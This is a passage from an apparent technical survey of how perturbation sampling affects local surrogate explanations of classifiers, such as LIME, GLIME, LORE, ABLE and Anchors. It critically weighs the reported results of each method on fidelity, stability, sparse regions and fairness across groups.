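LEAP had the best match on all eleven datasets, but the other rows don't support the idea that staying closer to the data is enough. The ball sampler had the second-lowest LID and the worst match, while random noise had the highest LID and the second-best match. The ball sampler may do badly because most of a small ball lies on one side of the decision boundary, which gives the surrogate little to fit. The two columns come from different datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive. A logistic regression also has the same coefficients everywhere, so sparse regions can't mislead a surrogate as they would with an erratic classifier.

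In a second test, closer to practice, Jia and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise spam among YouTube comments. They then added one word ten times to each test comment, choosing the word that was the strongest evidence for the opposite class according to the explanation. This changed the classifier's decision for 95.4% of comments when the explanations used LEAP and 87.3% when they used random noise, so LEAP's explanations predicted the classifier's behaviour better. But a comment that contains a word such as "projects" ten times in a row is very unlike real comments, so the test measured accuracy in a sparse region.

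### Images and text

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, keep LIME's division of an image into patches but replace the grey fill with blur, noise or altered contrast, which are milder changes and common in real photographs. They also weight each altered image by MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look to a human viewer. Neither change requires the classifier's training data. The altered images are less strange than LIME's, so fewer of them should fall in sparse regions, although the method does not measure density.

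One test compared the explanation of each of 25 pictures with the explanations of distorted versions of the same picture. The explanations were always closer on average with MS-SSIM weights than with LIME's usual weights. Matching the sampling to the distortion helped with the usual weights, but not consistently with MS-SSIM. The test measures stability, so it can't show that the explanations describe the classifier better. A change can also be too mild. If the classifier still recognises a slightly blurred ear, the ear gets a coefficient near zero, even though removing it would have changed the classification.

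For text, MeLIME replaces one word at a time with a word of related meaning. This can still go wrong. For example, it changed "elegant technology for the masses" in a film review to "elegant technology for wonderful masses". More recent work uses stronger generators. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variants of a text and claims they all stay close to real data. Fluency alone doesn't guarantee this, since a well-written film review can still differ from the ones the classifier was trained on. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) proposes photorealistic perturbations.

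### Do generated images improve explanations?

Generators need a lot of compute, so it matters whether the realism they add is what improves an explanation. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tests this for one family of methods. It studies Integrated Gradients, which explains image classifiers without fitting a surrogate. The method moves in a straight line from a reference image, usually all black, to the photograph, and adds up how strongly the classifier's score responds to each pixel along the way. With a black reference, the images on this line are darkened copies of the photograph, which some researchers consider too unnatural to be informative.

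Several recent methods therefore use flow or diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic picture step by step. Run backwards from the photograph, such a model finds a matching noise image, and the steps between them form a curved path that can replace the straight line. Kavak and Wachinger point out that this changes two things at once, the starting image and the path. They write any path from $x_0$ to $x_1$ as

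$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the departure from the straight line. The pixels' contributions always add up to $f(x_1) - f(x_0)$. A new starting image therefore changes the total, while a new path only divides the same total differently. For example, let $f = x_1 x_2$ for two pixels that both go from 0 to 1. A straight path credits each with 0.5. If the first pixel changes completely before the second starts, the second gets all the credit.

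They tested the two changes separately on three image datasets with two classifiers, using nine quality measures. This gave 48 comparisons for each type of generator. The table shows how often the simpler option was significantly better or worse; the rest of the comparisons showed no clear difference.

| Simpler option | Compared with | Flow model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | Curved path with the same ends | 10 better, 13 worse | 33 better, 3 worse |
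| Noise image matched to another photograph | The photograph's own noise image | 16 better, 4 worse | 17 better, 3 worse |
| Fresh random noise, straight path | Full generated path | 23 better, 5 worse | 40 better, 0 worse |

Averaging over 16 random noise images, with straight paths and no generator, ranked first among all 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that the generators mainly served as a computationally heavy way to replace the black image with noise. The evidence for this is strong for the diffusion model, but for the flow model, the curved path itself was about as good as the straight one. The images along a straight path from noise to a photograph hardly look natural, so realism can't explain why the simplest method did so well.

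Some of the measures replace pixels with an average colour and record how the classifier's output changes. This also creates unnatural images, so these measures may favour explanations that describe the classifier's behaviour on such images. The conclusion is also limited to flow and diffusion methods that work directly on pixels. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test methods that move through an autoencoder's compressed representation, and Integrated Gradients fits no surrogate, so the results leave open whether MeLIME's autoencoder helps. The results do show that a new method needs a comparison in which only the realism of the samples changes.

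### What realistic samples cost

Points that follow the data also inherit its correlations, which makes the effects of related features hard to separate. In a linear surrogate with two features, a correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

When two features are correlated, the standard errors of their coefficients in a linear surrogate grow by a factor of 1.7 for a correlation of 0.8 and 3.2 for 0.95. For the radius and perimeter of tumour cells, which have a correlation of about 0.998, the factor is nearly 16. Offsetting that would take about 250 times as many points. MeLIME can generate them if the classifier is quick to query, but DLIME has only the records in its cluster.

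Sampling more points doesn't help if they lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, as LEAP's do. If two features, such as home ownership and insurance, are always equal among the sampled points, LIME's ridge penalty splits the weight evenly between them, even when the classifier uses only one.

Realistic samples also don't show what the classifier does just outside the data, where it might, for example, treat 19-year-olds with high incomes erratically. They are harder to generate around an isolated applicant, because there are few real records nearby to base them on.

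Unrealistic points can be useful to someone looking for faults in a classifier. MeLIME's odd phrase "wonderful masses" raised the probability of a positive review from 0.71 to 0.82, and Botari and colleagues count this as a reason to trust the classifier less. Bobek and Nalepa also accept that explanations based on artificial samples could be valuable for debugging, but they built LUX for experts in fields such as medicine, who mostly want to know which patterns in real data a model relies on.

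## What changes when points are drawn close to the instance or to the decision boundary?

Methods that follow the data aim to make perturbed points plausible. Other methods place the points where they help most in fitting the surrogate, either close to the instance or at the decision boundary, where the classifier's prediction changes. Of these methods, several need no training data, so an outside auditor could use them, but hardly any check whether real cases occur where they sample.

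### Distant points waste queries

LIME samples points both near the instance and far from it, and relies on weights to make the explanation local. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". The weights limit the influence of distant points, but each of those points still requires a query to the classifier, and the fit is noisy because it depends mostly on the few nearby points.

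Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number of points, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is roughly how many equally weighted points would give an average of the same precision. Suppose the bank's features are unrelated, the applicant is average on all of them, and LIME samples without bins. With a kernel width of half a standard deviation, each feature multiplies the effective number by 0.6. From 5,000 queries, that leaves 648 effective points with four features and 30 with ten. With twenty features this calculation gives less than one, which means that one or two points determine the fit. An unusual applicant has even fewer effective points, because fewer draws land nearby. LIME's default weights are even enough to avoid this problem, but that also makes them hardly local.

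### LEMON and HF-LIME: sampling in a ball

LEMON, a variant of LIME from 2023, draws its points from the region that the kernel describes. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, reuse its sampler, which works like this:

1. Draw a random direction, by taking one value per feature from a bell curve and scaling the resulting vector to length 1.
2. Draw a distance $r$ from the instance, using the cumulative distribution below.
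3. Move from the instance by that distance in that direction, and query the classifier there.

$$F(r) \propto \int_0^{r} t^{\,n-1} K(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{scaled so that } F(r_{\max}) = 1$$

Here $K$ is the kernel, $n$ is the number of features and $r_{\max}$ is the radius of the ball. The factor $t^{\,n-1}$ appears because a ball has more volume further from its centre. If $K$ is constant, half of the points lie beyond 84% of the radius with four features, and beyond 93% with ten. So when there are many features, even a sampler designed to draw nearby points puts few of them right next to the instance.

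Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, keeps LEMON's sampler but replaces the linear surrogate with MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines). MARS adds up hinge functions such as $\max(0, \text{income} - 40{,}000)$, so the fitted line can bend. Their experiments also include LIME, which uses a linear surrogate as LEMON does but samples differently, so the effects of changing the sampling and the surrogate can be separated. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) between surrogate and classifier on 50,000 fresh points in the ball, for five datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's.

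The averages hide large differences between classifiers. These are the errors on a credit dataset with 15 features, at a kernel width of 0.5:

| Classifier | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Reduction from sampling | Further reduction from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.381 | 0.277 | 0.118 | 27% | 57% |
| Random forest | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 54% | 48% |
| Neural network | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 41% | 8% |

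Part of LEMON's gain comes from the choice of test points rather than from avoiding waste. The test points come from the distribution on which LEMON fits its surrogate, whereas LIME fits its surrogate to points centred on the average customer. On the credit data, the gain is smallest at a width of 1, where it is between 7% and 11%, and much larger at a width of 4. If the widths are in standard deviations, as in LIME, the test at width 4 covers applicants far outside the range that LIME sampled, so LIME's linear surrogate has to extrapolate. Its error for the neural network reaches 0.876 at that width, whereas always answering 0.5 would never give an error above 0.5.

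LEMON and HF-LIME don't account for the density of the data, because $F(r)$ contains only distances. Shrestha and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the ball sampler follows the distribution of the dataset around the instance. In their results on breast-cancer data with a width of about 4.2, LEMON's error for Naive Bayes was 0.001, against 0.513 for LIME. LEMON's error is most likely this low because the classifier gives the same answer almost everywhere that far from the data, where there are hardly any patients, so a constant surrogate fits almost perfectly.

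HF-LIME's lower error also doesn't guarantee a clearer explanation. HF-LIME calculates a feature's importance by aggregating the coefficients of that feature's hinges. Suppose the probability of default falls by 0.08 for each additional €10,000 of income. MARS can fit this straight line with two hinges that meet at some income, one with a coefficient of −0.08 above it and the other with a coefficient of +0.08 below it. If HF-LIME aggregates by adding, the coefficients cancel and income gets an importance of zero.

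### GLIME: moving the weights into the sampling

With unlimited points, weighted sampling gives the same surrogate as unweighted sampling from the product of density and weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove that this still holds with LIME's ridge penalty, provided that one divides the penalty by the average weight. For images, the new distribution is simple. LIME hides each patch with probability 1/2 and, in the version they analyse, multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ for every hidden patch. Their equivalent, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability

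$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives all pictures the same weight. At $\sigma = 1$ it hides 27% of the patches, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ about 2%.

The penalty explains much of what goes wrong in LIME at small widths. With 20 patches and $\sigma = 0.25$, a picture with half its patches hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The penalty then swamps the squared errors, as it can for tables. LIME's usual penalty shrinks relative to the data as the sample grows, so LIME and GLIME-Binomial approach the same explanation in the end. Tan and colleagues prove that the following numbers of samples are enough, up to a constant, to come within $\epsilon$ of it with probability $1-\delta$:

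$$n_{\text{LIME}} \sim \epsilon^{-2}\, d^{9}\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta), \qquad n_{\text{GLIME}} \sim \epsilon^{-2}\, d^{5}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta).$$

The GLIME paper concludes that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME. Its theorems don't establish this, because they give only sufficient sample sizes, and LIME might manage with far fewer than its bound. The evidence that GLIME converges faster is mainly experimental. The experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 most important patches across ten random seeds, using the Jaccard index, which is 1 when two sets are identical. At a kernel width of $\sigma = 0.25$, LIME reached only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. Removing the sample weights made LIME more stable at small widths, whereas removing the penalty helped only a little, so the tiny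 weights seem to be the main cause of the instability.

At $\sigma = 0.25$, however, the formula for GLIME-Binomial hides only about one patch in nine million, so a run of 400 samples would almost certainly consist of 400 copies of the original photograph. Such a run is perfectly stable but contains no information about any patch. Unless the code departs from the formula, the stability of GLIME-Binomial at this width is not evidence in its favour. The finding that it also needed fewer samples than LIME at larger widths is more persuasive.

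It's also doubtful how far the diagnosis applies to LIME as people use it. Tan and colleagues correctly give 0.25 as the default width for images, but LIME's library combines it with cosine distance, so a picture with half its patches hidden still gets a weight of about 0.5.

GLIME also allows other sampling distributions. GLIME-Gauss adds a little random noise to the image, so no one has to choose a colour for hidden patches. Its points can lie much closer to the image than LIME's, which are typically about 0.7 times the image's length away (treating the image as a vector of pixel values). Tan and colleagues mention that users could build correlations between features into the sampling, but none of the versions they test uses the density of the data.

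### When the neighbourhood is too small

A very small neighbourhood can make LIME's explanation worse, even though it ought to give the best one if closeness makes a function simpler. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) showed this in *S-LIME* by explaining a random forest trained on wine data, with LIME's binning turned off. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because almost all the weight lay on the instance itself, which left the regression nothing to fit. The same happens in LIME with binning. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

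Their remedy, s-LIME, draws equally weighted points whose spread shrinks with $\sigma$. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise to the instance. For an image, it dims each patch by a random fraction of up to $\sigma$, where LIME would hide it completely. The points therefore still differ from one another, however small $\sigma$ is. If the classifier is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient as $\sigma$ shrinks, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the instance.

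Gaudel and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ for each method and measured $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that fits no better than the best constant. The table shows the average $R^2$ for the COMPAS data on reoffending and for a diabetes dataset.

| Data and classifier | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
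| COMPAS, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 |

LIME and s-LIME both fit a linear surrogate, so s-LIME's gains come from its sampling. For logistic regression, the features the model uses are known, so explanations can also be checked without relying on the neighbourhood. On COMPAS, s-LIME found all of these features and LIME found 52%.

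The forests gain little or nothing because their output changes in steps. Suppose the bank uses a forest, and the step nearest to the applicant's income of €41,000 is at €45,000. If all the artificial incomes lie within €1,000 of €41,000, the forest's output doesn't change with income, so income's coefficient is zero. Gaudel and colleagues accept that such an explanation is mathematically correct but useless. They recommend a larger width or a rule-based surrogate.

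An applicant right at a step has the opposite problem, because narrowing the window makes the fitted line steeper even when the step is small. Suppose the probability drops by 0.04 at exactly €41,000. A line fitted to incomes spread evenly within €10,000 on either side has a slope of −0.03 per €10,000. Within €1,000 on either side, the slope is −0.30 per €10,000.

*Is this the Right Neighborhood?* describes the same dilemma for networks made of many linear pieces. The regression becomes numerically unstable if the neighbourhood is too narrow, and mixes several pieces if it is too wide. The paper proposes an adaptive sampling scheme and reports faithful, stable explanations over a range of widths. Gaudel and colleagues' results for a deep network that classifies time series suggest that no single width suits every instance. The best values of $\sigma$ for three instances were 0.0001, 0.003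 and 0.02.

Sampling closer to the instance can't fix every fault of a surrogate either. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), five coefficients approximated a classifier more closely as the neighbourhood shrank from samples with half of the features altered to samples with about a seventh altered. But at every setting, LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of two methods that impose a constraint on the surrogate. The paper attributes the gap to LIME's violation of that constraint, which no amount of sampling can fix.

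None of these methods checks density, but points drawn close to a typical applicant still mostly fall among real applicants, as Burger's measurements with small noise showed. Points drawn at the decision boundary may not, because the boundary can be anywhere, including where there are few real applicants.

### Local Surrogate: starting from the nearest boundary

The applicant with a default probability of 0.62 wants to know what separates them from people who get the loan. If everyone nearby is refused, points drawn around the applicant say little about that. Laugel and colleagues argue that a surrogate which is supposed to approximate the local decision boundary should be trained at that boundary. Their method, Local Surrogate, has five steps:

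1. Draw points in a ball around the instance, and let the ball grow until some point receives the other class.
2. Take the closest such point as the border point.
3. Draw points evenly from a new ball, centred on the border point.
4. Query the classifier on them.
5. Fit the surrogate to the answers and read the explanation from it.

A ball centred on the decision boundary contains both classes, which a ball around the instance might not. Its radius determines how much of the boundary the surrogate has to approximate.

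Laugel and colleagues first ran LIME on the half-moons dataset, where two classes form interlocking crescents. LIME's boundaries had similar slopes for instances in quite different places, although the forest classifier's real boundary curved. They think that features which matter everywhere obscure those which matter only locally.

They then tested fidelity on four real datasets, using random forests and test points from a small ball around the instance. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, so guessing scores 0.5. LIME-K is LIME with a narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset.

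| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

These results date from 2018 and compare Local Surrogate only with versions of LIME. They are still useful because tuning the kernel, as LIME-K does, hardly helps, so most of the gain comes from where the points lie. The design is fairer than many later ones because it tests all three surrogates on the same points, which surround the instance rather than the border point. But it favours boundary methods by using AUC, which depends only on how a surrogate ranks the two classes and ignores how closely it matches the probabilities.

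### LORE: evolving two balanced groups

LORE (local rule-based explanations), which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced, also insists on having both classes. It finds its points with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates, varies them and repeats. It runs the search twice, once for each class, with these two measures of fitness:

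$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = I_{b(z)=b(x)} + \big(1 - d(x,z)\big) - I_{z=x}$$

$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z) = I_{b(z)\neq b(x)} + \big(1 - d(x,z)\big) - I_{z=x}$$

Here $b$ is the classifier, $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, and $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the search for approvals, an approved artificial applicant at distance 0.4 from the refused applicant scores $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$. A refused artificial applicant at distance 0.1 scores only 0.9, so having the right class matters more than being close. The last term stops the search from settling on copies of the instance.

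Each search starts with 500 copies of the instance and runs for ten generations. In each generation, the algorithm selects the fittest candidates, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and replaces others with random values. LORE then trains a decision tree on the 1,000 points from both searches. The explanation is the path the instance follows through the tree. The tree also yields counterfactual rules, which show how to reach the other class by changing the fewest conditions.

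Neither fitness function includes density. The random replacements come from each feature's own distribution, so every value is realistic by itself, but the search can still give a 29-year-old 15 years in the same job. This can create the phantom branches that Bobek and Nalepa criticise, which contain no real case.

Another weakness of the search for refused applicants is that it rewards closeness to the instance but not to the decision boundary. If one group of points gathers around an income of €41,000 and the other just above €47,000, the tree may place its threshold anywhere between them. Guidotti and colleagues show a plot with denser points near the boundary, but the fitness function doesn't ensure this when the instance is far from the boundary.

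In one experiment, they trained the same type of tree on differently chosen points, which isolates the effect of the sampling. In the table, "fidelity" is the tree's agreement with the classifier on the tree's training points, measured by the F1 score. The last column is the share of suggested counterfactual cases on which the tree and the classifier agreed.

| Points used | Fidelity | Counterfactuals confirmed |
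|---|---|---|
| The 100 nearest real records | 0.855 | 35% |
| The same plus random points | 0.904 | 49% |
| The same, with the classes balanced by repetition | 0.965 | 49% |
| LORE | 0.993 | 59% |

Much of the gain in fidelity comes from balancing the classes, which needs no genetic algorithm. The genetic search seems to matter more for the counterfactuals, though about four in ten of LORE's counterfactuals would not have changed the classifier's decision.

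### EXPLAN: starting from the data

Rasouli and Yu argue in *EXPLAN* that Gaussian noise creates unlikely points and that a genetic search can produce points with too little variety. Their method draws 3,000 points from the distribution of the training data. It trains a random forest to imitate the classifier and estimates how much each feature contributes to each prediction. If a feature contributes about equally to the predictions for a point and for the instance, EXPLAN replaces the point's value with the instance's, which moves the point closer to the instance. For each class, it then repeatedly splits the points into two clusters and keeps the one nearer to the instance, as long as at least 250 points remain. Finally, it balances the classes by adding points interpolated between those of the rarer class, and trains a decision tree.

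EXPLAN relies more on the data than LORE does, but it never checks the finished points. Overwriting a value can create a combination of feature values that does not occur in the data, and interpolation can place points in a region that contains no data.

LORE and EXPLAN use the same kind of decision tree, so differences between their results mostly reflect the sampling. On the points that each method generated, LORE had higher fidelity in five of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and EXPLAN in four. Rasouli and Yu also measured precision, which is the share of correct classifications among the nearby real records that a rule covers. EXPLAN had higher precision in all nine combinations, by 5 to 10 percentage points. This may be partly because its rules are narrower. They had about three conditions on average, against fewer than two for LORE, and covered fewer records.

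Their measurements of variety support the criticism of genetic search. LORE's points differed mainly in a few features, which matters because a surrogate can't learn the effect of a feature that hardly changes. EXPLAN's points varied more evenly across features.

### ABLE: a pair of points on either side

The newest of the boundary methods is ABLE (adversarially bracketed local explanation), which Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, presented in November 2025. It borrows adversarial attacks from security research. Such an attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier change its answer. ABLE works as follows:

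1. Add a small amount of noise to the instance to get 150 neighbours.
2. Attack each neighbour until its class changes.
3. Attack the resulting point until it changes back.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 300 points from steps 2 and 3.

The two points in each pair lie just on opposite sides of the boundary. A surrogate can separate every pair only if it nearly follows the boundary, whereas many different surrogates could correctly classify 150 applicants who are all refused.

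Khadka and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on six datasets, with three neural networks per dataset. PGD, FGSM and etDF use the network's gradients, so they need access to its internals, while HopSkipJump only needs to query the network. The table gives averages over all 18 networks. Stability is the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after a slight change to the instance.

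| Method | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with etDF | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |

The experiment can't show what caused the gap in fidelity, because ABLE changes both the sampling and the surrogate. A logistic curve stays between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, unlike a straight line. The test points also differ, since Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lie within a total distance of 0.2 standard deviations from the instance, whereas two random records in a dataset with 23 unrelated features are about 6.8 apart. Almost any smooth network is nearly linear over such a short distance. Fitting a logistic regression to LIME's points and testing every method in the same ball would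 have separated these effects.

The stability scores are closer together, and GLIME does slightly better than the only version of ABLE that works without gradients. GLIME and LIME have the same fidelity. Equal fidelity is expected on tabular data if LIME runs with its default weights, which are so even that moving them into the sampling changes little.

ABLE does not check density, and its attacks search for the shortest way across the boundary, whether or not real cases vary in that direction. Categorical features make this worse because Khadka and colleagues convert them to numbers, and a small change to such a number can produce a value between two categories. In the mushroom dataset, where every feature is categorical, this could be a cap colour between two real ones. They describe no step that rounds such values back to a category.

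### A boundary that no applicant can cross

Suppose the bank's classifier would approve the refused applicant if they had either more than 15 years in the same job or an income above €85,000. The standard deviation is 6 years for time in the job and €20,000 for income, so the first border is 2.0 standard deviations away and the second is 2.2. Local Surrogate therefore starts from the first border, at a point that represents a 29-year-old with slightly more than 15 years in the job, who must have started work at 13 or 14.

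If the second ball has a radius of one standard deviation, the incomes in it never exceed €61,000. The class of each point then depends only on years in the job, so the surrogate gives income no weight. Yet among real 29-year-olds, only a high income leads to approval. The surrogate has high fidelity at the border it was trained on, but the applicant can't reach that border by following the explanation.

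Laugel and colleagues can defend their approach on the grounds that the surrogate must approximate the boundary. A classifier's decision depends on which side of the boundary an input falls, so a surrogate fitted only to refusals can't describe it. Classifiers also often place their boundaries in the gaps between groups of records, so a strict rule against sparse regions might exclude the boundary altogether. And the rule about 15 years is real, and a 45-year-old could benefit from it.

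The defence works for someone who wants to know what function the classifier computes near this applicant. It is much weaker for the applicant, who will probably read the explanation as a description of people like them. A compromise would be to look for the nearest border point that has enough real records around it, using a check such as the Local Outlier Factor. In the example, this would reject the border at 15 years in favour of the one at €85,000, which is only 0.2 standard deviations further away. Local Surrogate, LORE, EXPLAN and ABLE all lack such a step. To add it, Local Surrogate and ABLE would need access to real records, which they don't currently require.

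## What if the instance itself lies in a sparse region?

Better sampling can often avoid sparse regions, but not when the instance is in one. The 19-year-old who earns €180,000 has few real neighbours, and members of small groups may also have few. An explainer then has to use either real records that are far away or artificial ones that are close but describe hardly anyone.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 records of a single feature, debt, measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed. For an average applicant, the 150 nearest records lie within about 0.19 of the applicant. For an applicant 3 standard deviations above average, they lie within about 1.96, ten times as far. Only one or two records lie above 3, so almost all of these neighbours owe less than the applicant. Their average debt is 1.56, about halfway between the population average and the applicant's debt.

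Neighbours like these can bias the explanation. If the probability of default is $0.05x^2$ at debt $x$, its slope at 3 is 0.30. A straight line fitted to the 150 nearest records has a slope of about 0.19, which understates the effect of debt by more than a third. Keeping the radius at 0.19 would leave about two records, and the bank would need about 85,000 records in total to have 150 within that radius. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) warn in *OptiLIME* that DLIME, which fits its surrogate to training records alone, may approximate the classifier badly for this reason.

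An explainer who can query the classifier could instead invent 150 applicants within 0.19 of the instance and recover the slope of 0.30. But the classifier learned that part of the curve from a couple of records, so another classifier trained on the same data might well have a different slope there. The explanation would be faithful to the classifier, but we could learn little from it about how debt affects real people who owe that much.

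### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

How wide the neighbourhood can be depends partly on the surrogate. *Understanding surrogate explanations*, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, describes a trade-off between the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its explanation coverage (the radius of the ball sampled from). Shrinking the ball lets a surrogate of the same complexity fit better, or a simpler one fit equally well. The paper suggests fixing one or two of these properties and studying the rest. A user might fix the radius and look for the most accurate linear model with at most five coefficients, or require 90% accuracy and find the largest ball that allows it.

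They use a neural network trained on the half-moons data to show how the radius can change an explanation. They drew 2,000 points evenly from balls of different sizes around one instance and fitted a logistic regression to each set. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest ball but negative in the smaller ones, where accuracy was also higher. They recommend looking at a range of radii rather than searching for one correct radius.

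A radius doesn't show how many people an explanation covers, though. In the debt example, a ball of radius 0.19 holds 150 records around the average applicant and two around the applicant at 3. Poyiadzi and colleagues would draw 2,000 artificial points from either ball, and the two surrogates could have the same complexity, fidelity and radius. The number of real records in the ball is therefore also worth reporting for an unusual instance.

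### Rules that few records match

Anchors, the rule-based method from Ribeiro and colleagues, sets a minimum fidelity in advance and lets coverage vary. A rule's precision is the share of perturbed points satisfying it that the classifier assigns to the same class as the instance. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the method, explains that Anchors keeps only rules that very probably reach a chosen precision and looks for the one with the most coverage. Adding conditions to a rule usually raises its precision but shrinks its coverage.

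Suppose the 19-year-old's explanation is the rule "refuse if age is under 21 and income is above €100,000", and three of the bank's 1,000 records match its conditions. If the classifier refuses all three, the observed precision is 100%, but at 95% confidence the true precision could be as low as 37%. To establish a precision of at least 95% at the same confidence, the bank would need 59 matching records, all refused, which at three matches per thousand means nearly 20,000 records in total. If no record matches, the precision on real data is undefined.

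Anchors avoids the shortage by generating points that satisfy the rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, estimates precision from such samples with Hoeffding bounds, which limit how far an observed share is likely to be from the true one. With about 600 samples, the bound gives 95% confidence that the true precision is at most 0.05 below the measured one. Queries take little compute, so Anchors can easily meet its threshold in a region with no data. The guarantee then applies to artificial 19-year-olds with high incomes, whose other features may come from much older people.

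Low coverage should alert the user to a rule like this, but the software may not optimise coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), which analyses Anchors for text, the default implementation looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage takes a lot of computation and may need a collection of texts that isn't available. Shorter rules tend to cover more, but the rule above has only two conditions and covers almost nobody.

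Coverage also depends on the classifier. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports tests in which Anchors kept its precision above the default threshold of 0.95 throughout. Its rules had fairly high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex tree-based classifier. This is the same trade-off, since with precision held fixed, a more complex classifier allows only narrower rules.

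### Frost days in Poland

Sometimes the unusual cases matter most. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* studies a neural network that predicts frost damage in Polish municipalities from eight weather variables, using 15 years of spring and summer data. Only about 1% of the records are frost events.

The researchers build a neighbourhood for each test case as follows:

1. Divide the validation data into clusters of about ten points with the k-medoids algorithm, which represents each cluster by one of its own points, the medoid.
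2. Find the cluster that the test case belongs to, and pick one of the five medoids nearest to that cluster's medoid at random.
3. Move each feature of the test case a small random fraction of the way towards the chosen medoid, 5% on average.
4. Repeat until there are 100 points, discarding any that the network puts in a different class.

They compared this with adding Gaussian noise, using an explanation method based on the network's gradients. The choice affected the stability of the explanations for both classes, but much more for frost events than for ordinary days. This fits the debt example, since random noise is more likely to move a rare case away from the few records that resemble it. Part of the effect could come from distance, because a 5% step is very small.

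They then scored four explanation methods for robustness and consistency on about 300 frost events. Robustness is the average rank correlation between a case's explanation and those of its neighbours. Consistency is the rank correlation between the case's explanation and an average of its neighbours' explanations that gives closer neighbours more weight.

| Method | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
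| DeepLIFT | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of the other three | 79.0% | 89.2% |
| Layerwise Relevance Propagation | 76.8% | 89.9% |

These scores are high, but they compare explanations only with one another, so a method that was wrong in the same way everywhere would score 100%. Discarding points that change class also removes the neighbours whose explanations are most likely to differ. The network was also poor at predicting frost. Its F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of frosts it catches, was 0.51 for frost and 1.00 for ordinary days. If the two shares were equal, about half of its frost warnings would be false and it would miss about half of the frosts, so a farmer could get a very stable explanation of a wrong forecast.

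All four methods use the network's internals, so the scores don't carry over to LIME. Reporting results for the rare class separately is still useful for LIME, since an average over all test cases would hardly reflect the 1% that were frosts.

### Do small groups get worse explanations?

One would expect surrogates to be less faithful for minorities, who have fewer records. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this on four datasets. They fitted a separate LIME surrogate for each test case and checked whether it gave that case the same class as the classifier did. The table shows how far agreement for the worst-served group fell below the overall average, and the average gap between groups, both in percentage points.

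| Data and groups | Classifier | Worst group below average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Adult, sex | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law school, five racial groups | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Law school, five racial groups | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care, sex | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, two racial groups | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 |

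Average fidelity was above 85% in every case, so it did not reveal the two large gaps. But the group with the lowest fidelity wasn't always a minority. In Adult, that group's fidelity was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below the other group's, which is only possible if the other group makes up about a third of the data. Women make up about a third of Adult, so the group with the lower fidelity is men.

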